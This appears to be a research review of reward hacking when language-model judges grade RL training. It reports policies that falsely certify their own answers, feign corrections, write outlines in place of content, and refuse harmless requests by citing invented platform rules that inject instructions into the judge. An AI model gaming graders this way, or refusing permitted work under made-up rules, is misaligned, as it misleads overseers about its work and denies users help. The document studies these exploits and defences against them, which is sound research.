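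Many rubrics contain near-duplicate criteria, which make ordinary dropout less effective. If two criteria reward the same phrase and each has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the six reported comparisons. The largest gain, again for the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, comes from comparing a Block Dropout run at 25.9% with the weaker of two ordinary runs. The other ordinary run scored 26.2%, higher than both Block Dropout runs.

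Rubric Dropout mainly addresses judge error and the overuse of particular criteria. It can't add a penalty that the rubric lacks. Claude also graded with rubrics in these experiments, so its scores don't show whether a judge without a rubric would have preferred the resulting answers.

### Repairing rubrics before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RubricArmor, a system that tries to fix the rubric itself. A language model first writes a rubric from the prompt. An attacking model then writes an answer that meets every criterion but contains a serious fault. If a separate judge confirms the fault, another model revises the rubric, and the system accepts the revision only if the bad answer loses points and a reviewing model approves the new criteria. The process stops after seven rounds, or sooner if three in a row produce no accepted revision.

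In one example, the prompt asks for the capital of France. The original rubric checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that places Paris in Asia still gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location.

On nine sets of paired answers, the repaired rubrics scored the better answer higher 77.1% of the time on average, with ties counted as half. The figure was 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. The number of criteria per rubric barely changed, so the gain did not come from longer checklists.

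The team also trained three policies with the rubrics. The length-corrected win rate of Qwen2.5-7B on AlpacaEval rose from 28.9% to 30.2% with the original rubrics and to 33.6% with the repaired ones. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons across the three policies, including all those that corrected for length or style.

The paper acknowledges that this is indirect evidence of less reward hacking, because it reports final benchmark scores and not whether the training score diverged from an independent check. The attacks may also miss the gradual lengthening that Mahmoud and colleagues observed, because a repair begins only when a judge confirms a fault that substantially lowers an answer's quality. A single unnecessary disclaimer or list might never qualify.

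## Answers that claim to be correct or checked

In about a third of the cases Mahmoud and colleagues classified in which a judge wrongly gave credit, the answer omitted required content and the judge filled it in. A policy can encourage this mistake by stating that the missing content is there. This is self-certification, which means claiming without evidence that an answer is correct, complete or checked. Several teams found that their policies began to write such claims during training, even though nobody had deliberately added a bonus for self-praise to the reward. One later experiment did add such a bonus.

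### A derivation that the answer only announced

The most detailed measurements come from Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*. They compared two ways of preparing a policy for reinforcement learning. Both used a larger teacher model that could see the rubric, which the policy never saw. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the policy learned to imitate complete answers written by the teacher. In on-policy distillation (OPD), the policy wrote its own answers and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Reinforcement learning followed, with Qwen3-32B as the training judge, which marked each criterion true or false without explanation.

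One science question asked for a Boltzmann distribution and its partition function under a minimum-separation constraint. The distribution gives the probability of each arrangement of a system at a given temperature, and the partition function *Z* is the sum that makes those probabilities add up to 1. The policy prepared by distillation wrote

$$Z = \sum_{\{n_i\}} e^{-\beta \sum_{i=1}^{M} n_i \epsilon_i}, \qquad P(\{n_i\}) = \frac{e^{-\beta E(\{n_i\})}}{Z}$$

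and restricted the sum to arrangements whose occupied sites are more than *D* apart. Here *n<sub>i</sub>* shows whether site *i* is occupied, ε<sub>*i*</sub> is the energy of that site, *E* is the total energy and β depends on the temperature. A reader can try the formula on a small case. With three sites of equal energy ε and *D* = 1, the allowed arrangements are the empty one, three with a single occupied site, and one with both ends occupied, so *Z* = 1 + 3e<sup>−βε</sup> + e<sup>−2βε</sup>. The judge gave this answer 0.648.

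The policy prepared by imitation got full marks, 1.000, on the same question. Its answer announced a combinatorial count, a partition function and a derived distribution, but the published excerpt contains no formula for any of them. It continued with "The answer is at least 7000 words long" and ended with "The response meets the rubric criteria." The claim about length was almost certainly false, because 7,000 English words normally take more than the 8,192 tokens that fit in the judge's context.

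### Regrading that demands evidence

To find similar answers, the researchers searched for mentions of the rubric and for phrases about an answer's own correctness, structure, length or numerical content. At step 600 of reinforcement learning, the search flagged 3,082 of 4,096 answers (75.2%) from the policy prepared by imitation.

The same judge then graded the flagged answers again under new instructions, which barred it from giving credit for claims alone and required it to quote supporting text for every content criterion it marked as met. The researchers removed credit for a criterion if the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or only asked for an answer.

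The mean score over all 4,096 answers fell from 0.830 to 0.422 after the regrading, and to 0.404 after the check on quotations. Unflagged answers kept their scores, so the flagged ones lost about 0.57 each on average. Regrading with the new instructions accounted for about 96% of the fall, which suggests that the judge could often detect missing content when prompted to look for it.

The table also includes a second run with imitation, in which the policy learned a different exploit and the researchers used a different search:

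| Preparation before reinforcement learning | Step | Answers flagged | Original score | Score after regrading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, teacher told to maximize the score | 600 | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| On-policy distillation | 600 | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |
| Imitation, teacher told to write a complete answer | 896 | 42.6% | 0.677 | 0.362 |

The small fall in the distilled policy's mean score is weak evidence that the stricter instructions are fair to honest answers. The judge regraded only 1.7% of that policy's answers, so the mean could not have fallen by more than about 0.017. Applying the stricter instructions to a random sample of unflagged answers would be a better test.

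The difference between the two methods was much smaller under a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, which graded every answer to 500 questions outside the training set and also had to quote evidence. It gave the 7-billion-parameter policies 0.815 after imitation and 0.829 after distillation. This comparison may involve different checkpoints from the one above, and GPT-4o-mini was the weak, easily exploited judge in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues. Even so, the gap between 0.404 and 0.815 makes it uncertain how much the claims had replaced content.

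### When all eight answers get full marks

Before the regrading, all eight answers received full marks in 211 of the 512 prompt groups (41.2%). The policy therefore learned nothing from the rubric score in these groups, although length penalties or other parts of the reward could still differ between answers.

This makes it hard for a policy to return to writing answers that do the work. If seven answers only announce a derivation and score 1.0, while the eighth supplies the formulas and scores 0.648, the standard GRPO formula gives the eighth an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others 0.38. Training therefore suppresses the only answer that contains physics. Once the policy has stopped writing such answers, every score in the group is the same, so the advantages are all zero and training no longer pushes the policy away from such answers or back toward them.

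### Outlines in place of answers

Wang, Shi and colleagues suspect that the claims began with the teacher. It was told to maximize the rubric score without mentioning the rubric, and its answers may have combined real content with assurances that they met the requirements. A policy that imitates those answers learns both. Reinforcement learning can then favour the assurances, which are easier to produce than real content and still earn reward from the judge.

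The third row of the table comes from a run in which the teacher's instructions were different. They called for a complete answer and didn't mention maximizing the score. During reinforcement learning, the policy from this run increasingly wrote instructions for answering the question. Asked to explain why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it wrote that the answer should "Provide a quantitative example" of wear and "Discuss the performance implications" of defragmentation. It supplied neither, and the judge awarded 30 points out of 30.

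The search for this pattern flagged answers with at least five bullet points that began with words such as "Discuss" or "Provide". It can also flag legitimate step-by-step advice, so the 42.6% may include answers that were not hacked. The large fall after regrading shows that many of the flagged answers did lack the content the rubric required.

Changing the teacher's instructions may have affected which exploit the policy found, but it didn't stop the judge from crediting missing content. The distilled policy used neither exploit in these runs, possibly because it never trained on whole answers from the teacher. The analysis doesn't report how often a policy prepared with neither imitation nor distillation gave answers that exploited the judge, so it can't show how much of the difference came from imitation making the problem worse and how much from distillation preventing it.

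### Why a judge may accept a claim as evidence

In ordinary writing, a text's description of itself is often true, so it gives a judge some evidence. Suppose half of all answers to a question contain the required derivation. Of these, 80% also include a statement that the derivation is there, compared with 10% of the answers without one. An answer with that statement then has a 0.40/(0.40 + 0.05) chance of containing the derivation, or about 89%. A judge that relied on the statement would be right most of the time on a fixed set of such answers.

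Training destroys this relationship. Announcing a derivation takes one sentence and earns credit, so the policy learns to do it in every answer. The chance that an announced derivation exists then falls back to 50%, or lower if the policy has stopped writing derivations. A judge that doesn't change during training will still treat the announcement as strong evidence.

A claim may also match a criterion better than the real content does. If a criterion requires the answer to derive the partition function, the sentence "the partition function is derived" repeats its wording, whereas an actual derivation is a series of equations that the judge has to follow. Some requirements, such as an exact number of words or punctuation marks, take a language model many steps to check, so it is more likely to accept a count stated in the answer.

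### Self-praise in earlier training runs

He, Li and colleagues at Meta (2025, *AdvancedIF*) had the same problem when they trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. The model received a reward of 1 if the judge found that its answer met every criterion, and 0 otherwise. Early in the experiments, it began adding statements such as "all instructions are followed" and "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!" to its answers.

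Their examples also include feigned corrections. One prompt asked for an invitation to a child's birthday party with only five exclamation marks. The policy trained against the unmodified judge wrote one with 14, then stated, "Total of 5 exclamation points used". It rewrote the invitation several times, supposedly to meet the limit, but the version it labelled final still had ten.

As a first countermeasure, He et al. built a better judge by fine-tuning Llama 4 Maverick on human verdicts for individual criteria. This raised its agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728 on the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. They report that this judge was more robust to reward hacking. In their published example, the policy trained against it wrote one clean invitation and made no claims about it. But the invitation has ten exclamation marks, so the policy still disobeyed the instruction even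 though it no longer made the false claim.

They also added two criteria to every rubric. The response had to be clean, without "weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation", and complete, with no cut-off last sentence. Because the reward was all or nothing, a response that failed either criterion received no reward. If each criterion had counted equally, a response with self-praise would have lost only a ninth of the reward on a rubric of seven criteria plus these two, and the policy might have gained more than that by misleading the judge on the other seven.

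When asked for number jokes for a kindergarten class, a policy without the added criteria followed each joke with a note on the requirements the joke met. It then wrote that it had revised the second joke to mention the number 3, although the original already mentioned it. It printed the whole set twice more with the new wording and then started another copy. With the criteria, the policy wrote five jokes and stopped.

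He and colleagues state that the two criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they offer only a qualitative comparison and don't count the claims before and after. The complete method raised the policy's score on their own benchmark from 51.4% to 58.1%, as graded by OpenAI's o3-mini. That gain reflects everything in the training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the criteria. On IFEval, where programs check whether responses follow the instructions, the score went from 89.9% to 90.0%, although it had little room to rise.

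Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, chose a harsher penalty. At the Chinese company Ant Group, they trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on writing, emotional support and other open-ended tasks. In early runs, which covered only a few abilities, rewards jumped suddenly without real improvement. They examined answers with unusually high rewards, grouped the recurring tricks by type and wrote a filter for later training.

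The filter checks for "prefatory sycophancy", such as "This is a great question", and "laudatory self-evaluation", such as "The following content is a well-structured and comprehensive response" or a closing note that the response is objective and accurate. Any answer with either feature scores zero, whatever its other merits. Other policies have put similar self-assessments inside refusals that cite invented rules.

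Huang, Zhuang and colleagues describe this filter as deterministic, but the published version is a set of instructions for a language model. The instructions define terms in detail (praise counts as flattery only when it is aimed at the user's question, for example), but the model applying them can still make mistakes. The researchers report that the filter made training much more stable and allowed longer runs. They give no figures for this, and the finished model's average gain of 5.2 points on open-ended benchmarks doesn't isolate the filter's contribution.

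The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a similar defence. Programs check instructions such as length limits, and a language model judges those that require interpretation. A further "hack-check layer" looks for answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. For open-ended tasks, the judge also receives rules intended to eliminate reward hacking. The report presents false claims as a potential problem, but it does not say how often the model being trained made them or measure how well the extra layer worked.

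### Honest reports of checking

A ban on all self-evaluation may also remove useful statements. Someone who asks for a budget benefits from knowing that the model added the columns again and found the same total. A filter that gives such an answer a score of zero could teach the model to hide its checks or stop doing them. Neither Huang, Zhuang and colleagues nor He and colleagues measured these effects.

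An honest report differs from self-certification in that the check actually happened, and a judge can establish this only if the check leaves something to inspect. "Substituting *x* = 3 into 2*x* + 6 gives 12, as required" contains a calculation that the judge can repeat, while "I verified the solution" contains nothing to inspect. Wang, Shi and colleagues inspected longer answers from their distilled policies and found checks of units and final expressions, which are evidence of this kind. A bare claim of verification could still be true, but the judge has no basis for rewarding it.

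The instructions they gave GPT-4o-mini deny credit when the answer's own claim is the only support for a criterion, but a self-certifying sentence doesn't cancel real evidence elsewhere in the answer. A correct derivation followed by "this derivation is complete" therefore keeps its credit, whereas Ant Group's filter could give the same answer zero. The filter discourages self-praise more strongly but is more likely to penalize good work.

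If an answer claims that the model checked something with an outside tool, a judge needs more than the answer's text to verify the claim. Kimi K2's developers trained a separate judge to find sentences that make factual claims the context doesn't support. The context includes the results of the model's tool calls, so such a judge could compare a claim about a search with what the search returned.

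A record of tool use does not prove that a model did the work it claims. GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. OpenAI called this "calculator hacking" and found that it made up most of the model's deceptive behaviour in deployment. OpenAI traced it to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools. This leaves open whether a language model did the grading, since a reward that only counted browser calls, with no judge involved, would have had the same flaw.

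## Judges without a reference answer, tested against exact checks

A judge may miss a mistake in an answer even when the answer shows its working. To measure how often this happens during training, researchers can use problems with known answers, hide those answers from the judge, and use them as an exact check on its verdicts. Judging is harder in these experiments than it was for the verifiers that accepted "Thought Process:" or a lone brace, because those verifiers were given the correct answer.

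### A model that graded its own arithmetic

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) used Qwen3-4B as both policy and judge on GSM8K. Zhou calls this setup self-play. In each round of training, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and graded them from 0 to 1 without seeing the reference answers. Answers that scored 0.5 or more counted as accepted, and DPO then trained the model to prefer an accepted answer to a rejected one.

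Zhou made the policy reply in a short structured format, without its usual reasoning, to keep accuracy low and give the judge many wrong answers to grade. Qwen3-4B solves about 93% of these problems when it can reason, but it got about 20% right in this format.

Averaged over three runs, the judge accepted 71.6% of the policy's answers to 1,319 test questions before training and 93.8% after, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The judge already accepted many wrong answers before training, which accounts for 51 points of the final 74-point gap between acceptance and accuracy.

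The same model wrote and judged the answers, so training might have made it a laxer judge. To test this, Zhou had the untrained model grade the answers to 128 questions. It accepted 65% of the wrong answers written before training and 89% of those written after, so the answers had changed. In another control, Zhou rewarded exact matches with the hidden answers and kept the rest of the training the same. The gap between acceptance and accuracy stayed flat, and accuracy rose by about three points.

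The wrong answers that fooled the judge after training were shorter on average than those that had fooled it before. They were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic mistakes. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives a similar example from a separate experiment. In the problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but added them to get 31 instead of 41, and the judge, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted the answer.

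### How the policy's accuracy limits the gap

If *a* is the policy's accuracy, *f* the judge's false-positive rate and *m* the share of correct answers it rejects, the gap between acceptance and accuracy is

$$\text{gap} = (1-a)\,f - a\,m$$

Before training, *a* was 0.209, *f* was 0.651 and *m* was about 0.036, so the gap was 0.515 − 0.008, or 0.507. With any judge, the gap can't exceed 1 − *a*, because a judge can't accept more than 100% of answers. A policy that is often wrong therefore has more to gain from a lenient judge.

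When Zhou let the policy reason normally on a variant of the same kind of problem, its accuracy was 83.6%, so the gap could be at most 16.4 points. After training, it was 8.6 points. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers, but there were few of them. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the policy started at 89.3% accuracy, and after training the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than were correct. The 74-point gap therefore comes from a policy that Zhou had deliberately handicapped, although a capable policy could be wrong just as often on much harder problems.

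### Errors that other judges also accepted

Zhou gave the Qwen3-4B policy's answers to judges that had played no part in its training. The table shows the run with the smallest effect. The last two columns are calculated from the published error rates and an accuracy of about 20%:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | After | All answers accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the training judge | 65.1% | 90.6% | 72% | 92% |
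| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 54% | 58% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 81% | 93% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 66% | 85% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% | 50% | 57% |

Only the exact check showed that the policy had learned no arithmetic. A developer who used Qwen3-14B as the independent check would have seen the policy's score rise from about 65% to 80% and concluded that it had improved. Every other judge in the table would have led to the same conclusion, as would the unanimous verdict of three judges from different companies.

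The exact check also reveals mistakes that the judges share. After training, Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accepted the same 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their errors were independent. Developers who relied on unanimous agreement would have counted all 581 as correct.

Using the three judges together as the reward didn't solve the problem either. The share of the policy's wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41.2% to 73.3%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which had no role in that reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

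This kind of evidence is limited to tasks where answers can be checked exactly, and on those tasks a developer could use the exact check as the reward instead of a judge. The experiments show that judges can share errors on school arithmetic, but any claim that they do so to the same extent on essays or medical advice is an inference.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou attributes this to anchoring, in which the answer being judged influences the verdict because the judge hasn't committed to an answer of its own. Even when told to solve the problem itself and to reject when unsure, the judge accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers to 128 questions.

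Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and counted the policy's answer as correct only if they matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, or about one wrong answer accepted in the sample, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout. The same requirement lowered a Llama judge's rate to 3.5%.

Anchoring may not be the whole explanation. The standard judge had to return a score and then an explanation, in at most 256 tokens. Writing an answer first lets the judge work on the problem before scoring, and the matching rule replaces its general impression with a comparison of two numbers. Either change could help even a judge that wasn't anchored.

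In the stricter version, blind solving, the verifier solves the problem without seeing the policy's answer, and the policy gets the reward only if the two final answers match. A wrong answer can pass only when the verifier reaches the same wrong answer, so the false-positive rate can't exceed the verifier's error rate, which is 7% for a verifier that is right 93% of the time. In practice the false-positive rate was about 1%, because two wrong answers to an arithmetic problem usually differ.

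This amounts to exact matching against an answer key written by a language model. One solution can be used to grade every answer the policy writes to the same question, which saves compute.

### Five runs with Gemma

Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. Each of the five runs used a different random seed and a test on the same 256 questions:

| Seed | Judge's acceptance, before | After | Accuracy, before | After |
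|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.2% | 81.3% | 24.2% | 23.4% |
| 1 | 65.6% | 86.3% | 24.2% | 23.4% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 59.8% | 24.2% | 23.0% |
| 3 | 65.2% | 81.6% | 24.2% | 25.4% |
| 4 | 65.2% | 64.1% | 24.2% | 24.2% |

With seed 0, the judge accepted 41 more answers after training, but two fewer were correct. Acceptance rose significantly in three of the runs and did not rise in the other two.

Qwen3-4B, grading the same answers in the standard way, also accepted far more of the wrong ones from seeds 0 and 1 after training (62% and 64%, up from 35%), but not from seed 2. Training had therefore led the policy to make errors that judges other than its own also accepted. These errors may differ from those in the Qwen runs. In the three runs where acceptance rose, the share of answers cut off at the length limit rose from 14% to 40–44%, so the judge may have been accepting some unfinished solutions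 as well as neat but mistaken ones.

### Blind solving as the reward

For seeds 0 to 2, Zhou also trained Gemma with blind solving as the reward and Qwen3-4B as the verifier. The false-positive rate stayed at about 0.5%, with the verifier accepting one of more than 190 wrong answers, on an ambiguous question. The pass rate nearly matched the policy's accuracy throughout. In a similar experiment with Qwen3-4B as the policy, the verifier accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

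The reward prevented hacking, but the policies didn't get better at arithmetic. Gemma's accuracy on the 256 questions started at 24.2% and ended at 21.1%, 25.8% and 23.1%. On the full test set, seed 0 fell from 19.4% to 17.7%. Training was short, and even the exact reward had added only three points for Qwen, so a longer run might do better. But the experiments don't yet show that this reward is useful for teaching a skill.

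Blind solving also takes more compute. The verifier could use up to 2,048 tokens with reasoning turned on, compared with 256 for the ordinary judge. The verifier also has to be able to solve the problems. When it gets one wrong, it rejects correct answers and may reward a policy for making the same mistake. A policy that shares many of the verifier's errors would get more undeserved reward than these results suggest.

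The judge's ability matters a lot in programming tasks. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 problems, then let a judge pick a program it accepted. No model was trained, but choosing from more candidates has a similar effect because it favours whatever the judge accepts. With Qwen3-1.7B judging its own programs, the gap between acceptance and success on hidden tests grew from 20 points with one candidate to 59 with all 16. Making this judge write its own solution first widened the gap to 64 points, because most of its solutions were wrong. The same requirement reduced the gap for an 8-billion-parameter judge from 38 points to 23, and a 14-billion-parameter judge did no better.

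The method also requires a final answer that can be matched. Two good replies to a worried patient won't be identical, and Zhou leaves such open-ended tasks to future work.

### Runs that improved the policy

Some policies improve when a judge without a reference answer supplies the reward. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With the numbers 2, 3, 5 and 7, one way to reach 19 is (7 × 3) − 2. An untrained copy of the model judged each solution, and a program checked the judge's verdicts without affecting the reward.

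The researchers tried four prompts for the judge. With three of them, the policy found exploits that raised its reward while its real success rate suffered. With the most explicit prompt, the reward followed the program's verdicts, and the policy improved by about 20%, as much as a policy trained on the program itself. Countdown is probably a favourable test for the judge, because a solution takes a search to find but only a line of arithmetic to check.

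Simonds and colleagues also trained the model on integration problems. The policy improved even though the judge accepted about 10% of wrong solutions. A policy can also improve when the judge is weaker than it is. GPT-4o scored 42% on a 20-problem university integration contest, yet the score of a policy trained on its verdicts rose from 50% to 67%.

Wang found less encouraging results on GSM8K. Wang used GRPO to train small Qwen2.5 policies, which wrote ordinary worked solutions, against judges that saw only the question and the solution. Of the 12 combinations of policy and judge tested, acceptance rose in all 11 where Wang recorded it, but none of the 12 raised average accuracy on new problems by more than four points at any stage. With one judge, acceptance rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Zhou's restricted format and use of DPO therefore can't be the only causes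 of the problem.

Training with an exact reward raised the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judges were limiting its improvement. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy made no clear progress with the exact reward either, so the judges alone can't explain its failure to improve.

### An exact check on the reasons given

An exact check usually covers only the final answer. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can also check the explanation. Their model explains why an access-control system allowed or blocked an action by an AI agent. The decision depends on ten features, such as the user's role and the destination of the data, which have 124,416 possible combinations. A program can go through every combination and find the minimal sufficient reasons for a decision, which are the smallest sets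 of features that guarantee it whatever values the other features take.

Suppose the system blocks a request because the sender is an intern and the destination is a public website. An explanation that cites only those two features gets a perfect score. One that also cites six irrelevant features has full recall but a precision of 2/8, and the harmonic mean of the two gives it a score of 0.4. A weaker check that tested only whether the cited features guarantee the decision would give both explanations full marks.

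The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on this weaker check, also a program, and measured the true score as well. On new cases, the trained policy scored 0.940 on the weaker check, but its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Policies trained on the exact check averaged 0.871. The hacked explanations cited more features but used fewer words, so monitoring length would have missed the change. Rubrics that reward coverage without penalizing irrelevant material can be exploited in a similar way.

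Arunkumar and colleagues repeated this comparison ten times with other models and software. The weaker check always led to a lower true score than the exact one, but by 0.02 to 0.10, compared with more than 0.20 in the original runs. They tested several explanations for the difference, and none accounted for it.

In another run, the language model Claude Haiku read each explanation and listed the features it cited. A program still decided which of these were relevant and calculated the reward. The policy finished with a true score of 0.865, about the same as with the exact check. In a separate test, this verifier ranked the worse of two prepared explanations higher 9% of the time, compared with 21% for the weaker check.

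This was a single run, and the language model had the easy task of recognizing which features a text mentioned, not whether they explained the decision. The result supports giving a judge a narrow task and leaving the rest to a program, but it doesn't show that a language model could have judged the reasons itself. The exact check still allows a favourable conclusion about this run, whereas a stronger language model might have approved the explanations because it shared the first model's errors.

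### Rule violations that never happened

In the cases so far, the judge graded the policy's own answers. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy whose reward depended on what another model did. The policy, a Qwen3-4B model, acted as a customer of a simulated flight-booking service and tried to make the service's AI agent break any of 20 rules. During training, programs checked 16 rules, and a language-model judge helped check the other four.

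One of those four, which the reward weighted most heavily, required the agent to get the customer's explicit confirmation before changing a booking or making a new one. During GRPO training, the number of violations the judge reported rose from 133 to 302 over successive checkpoints. A program then searched the same records for booking actions taken without confirmation and verified none of the reported violations.

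More than 90% of the agent's actions were searches, and it almost never made or changed bookings, so it had few chances to break the rule. The policy had apparently learned to steer conversations toward replies that the judge wrongly flagged as violations. Training also made the conversations longer, which gave the judge more replies to flag, but a policy trained with DPO on the same schedule showed no similar rise.

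The human labels provide a check in case the program's definition was too narrow. Two of the researchers labelled 208 examples across the four rules and disagreed on one. The judge matched their labels only 39.6% of the time. It reported violations in 77% of the examples, while the researchers found them in 20%. All the violations of the confirmation rule that the judge reported were false.

Before this, the researchers had checked only whether the judge gave the same verdict when asked twice. It did more than 90% of the time, because its errors were consistent. A policy can exploit consistent errors more easily than random ones, since the same behaviour keeps earning the reward.

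Mishra and colleagues then replaced the judge with programs that checked all 20 rules. Under these checks, the number of rules that their best policies got the agent to break fell from 12 to 11, while the untrained comparison model's count stayed at seven. Training had therefore taught the policies to find real violations, although the GRPO policy had also learned to produce false ones.

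## Refusals under invented rules that won over stronger judges

Most requests to a chatbot have no exact answer to check against. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, 2026) tested whether, for such requests, a judge that reasons before scoring is better for training than one that outputs a score directly. The researchers used one strong model as a substitute for true preference and measured smaller judges and policies against it. By that model's scores, the reasoning judges were better for training. But when the researchers read answers from one of the highest-scoring policies, they found that it refused harmless requests and justified the refusals with rules it had invented.

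### A strong model in place of true preference

The stand-in was GPT-OSS-120B, an openly released reasoning model from OpenAI that Mahmoud and colleagues also used as their stronger training judge. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and Liu and colleagues used about 164,000 of its scores to train judges based on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They then used GRPO to train policies against these judges for up to 1,200 steps and had GPT-OSS-120B grade the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

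The non-reasoning judges learned to output only the score. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning as well as its scores, a step known as distillation. Reinforcement learning followed, with the reward

$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81}$$

Here *s* is GPT-OSS-120B's score, *ŝ* is the judge's score and 81 is the square of the largest possible error. A judge that gives 5 to an answer that GPT-OSS-120B scored 8 gets 1 − 9/81, or about 0.89. This stage mostly taught the judges to finish their verdicts in the right format. The share of malformed verdicts fell from 5–10% to less than 1%.

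A small judge in this experiment only has to predict GPT-OSS-120B's scores, so its errors are easy to measure. But the experiment treats those scores as correct, so it can't count GPT-OSS-120B's errors.

### Judges that scored without reasoning

Most policies trained against non-reasoning judges eventually received the maximum score of 9 from them. GPT-OSS-120B's scores for the same policies rose and then fell. This happened with every size of judge and with all three starting policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Larger judges generally delayed the decline and allowed a higher peak. Liu and colleagues also tried KL penalties of four strengths, from 0.001 to 0.1, with the 14-billion-parameter judge and the Llama policy, but none prevented the decline.

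Larger judges also reduced the problem but did not solve it in Wang's experiments on school arithmetic, where the judges answered yes or no without reasoning. Late in training, Qwen2.5 judges with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters accepted 99%, 86% and 47% of the smaller policy's wrong answers. A Llama judge with 8 billion parameters accepted 76%, so size was not the only factor.

### Scores that kept rising

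For policies trained against reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, GPT-OSS-120B's scores rose along with the training scores, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Because the two scores did not diverge, the usual test for reward hacking would not have flagged these policies. For policies trained against the smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, GPT-OSS-120B's scores still declined, though less than with the non-reasoning judge of the same size.

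Liu and colleagues then read answers from the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. One prompt requested at least 350 words on the habits a person should change to become successful. After 1,100 training steps, the policy replied that the platform's rules did not allow it to write essays, and offered help with other things. It added an end-of-response marker and a comment, worded like a grader's, that the refusal was correct and gave a clear reason. Then it set out the supposed rules, which banned writing text of any length and even mentioned the topic of the request. The rest of the answer repeated that the request broke the rules. The researchers inspected 100 of the policy's answers by hand and found that it consistently used this strategy.

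GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning shows that it treated the invented rule as real, concluded that the request was forbidden, and judged a refusal to be the right response. It noted that the answer contained no adversarial content and gave it 9 out of 9. Getting a model to treat text as instructions when it should only read or grade that text is known as prompt injection.

The invented rules make this exploit harder to catch than an empty claim to have derived a formula. If the platform really did forbid essays, a short refusal would be a complete answer, and the judge would find nothing missing.

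The judge's instructions already warned against such tricks, because Liu and colleagues had seen policies attempt them in preliminary runs. The instructions marked where the answer began and ended, and included a rule to treat any answer crafted to get a high score as very poor. The team then changed the format, content and structure of the instructions and added a description of this particular pattern. They also put rules in the system message, which GPT-OSS-120B is trained to rank above other text. The model still failed to detect the pattern.

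They report no scores for these attempts, so some versions may have helped a little. When Wang, Shi and colleagues made a judge quote evidence for each criterion, it withdrew most of the credit it had given to empty claims. Requiring quotes might help less here, because a judge that accepts the invented rules could quote them as evidence.

### High scores on a public benchmark

The refusals also scored well with GPT-4.1, which had no role in the training. GPT-4.1 is the judge for Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark that compares each answer with one from a fixed opponent model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash on the 250 creative-writing prompts, higher than several much larger models. It scored only 39.1% against o3-mini on the 500 hard prompts, which include software engineering and mathematics questions.

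Liu and colleagues trained a second Llama policy against an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers. The reward for an answer was the share of the other seven answers in its group that it beat. Eight answers make 28 pairs, so this training took about six times as long as training with separate scores, and the team did not attempt larger experiments. The resulting policy did well on both parts of the benchmark:

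| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the pairwise judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the pointwise judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4% | 8.2% |

The model in the last row is much larger but from the same Llama generation, so its scores give some idea of the starting point. All these scores include the benchmark's correction for style. Without it, the policy trained with the pairwise judge scored 99.2% and 97.2%, higher than every other model in the comparison.

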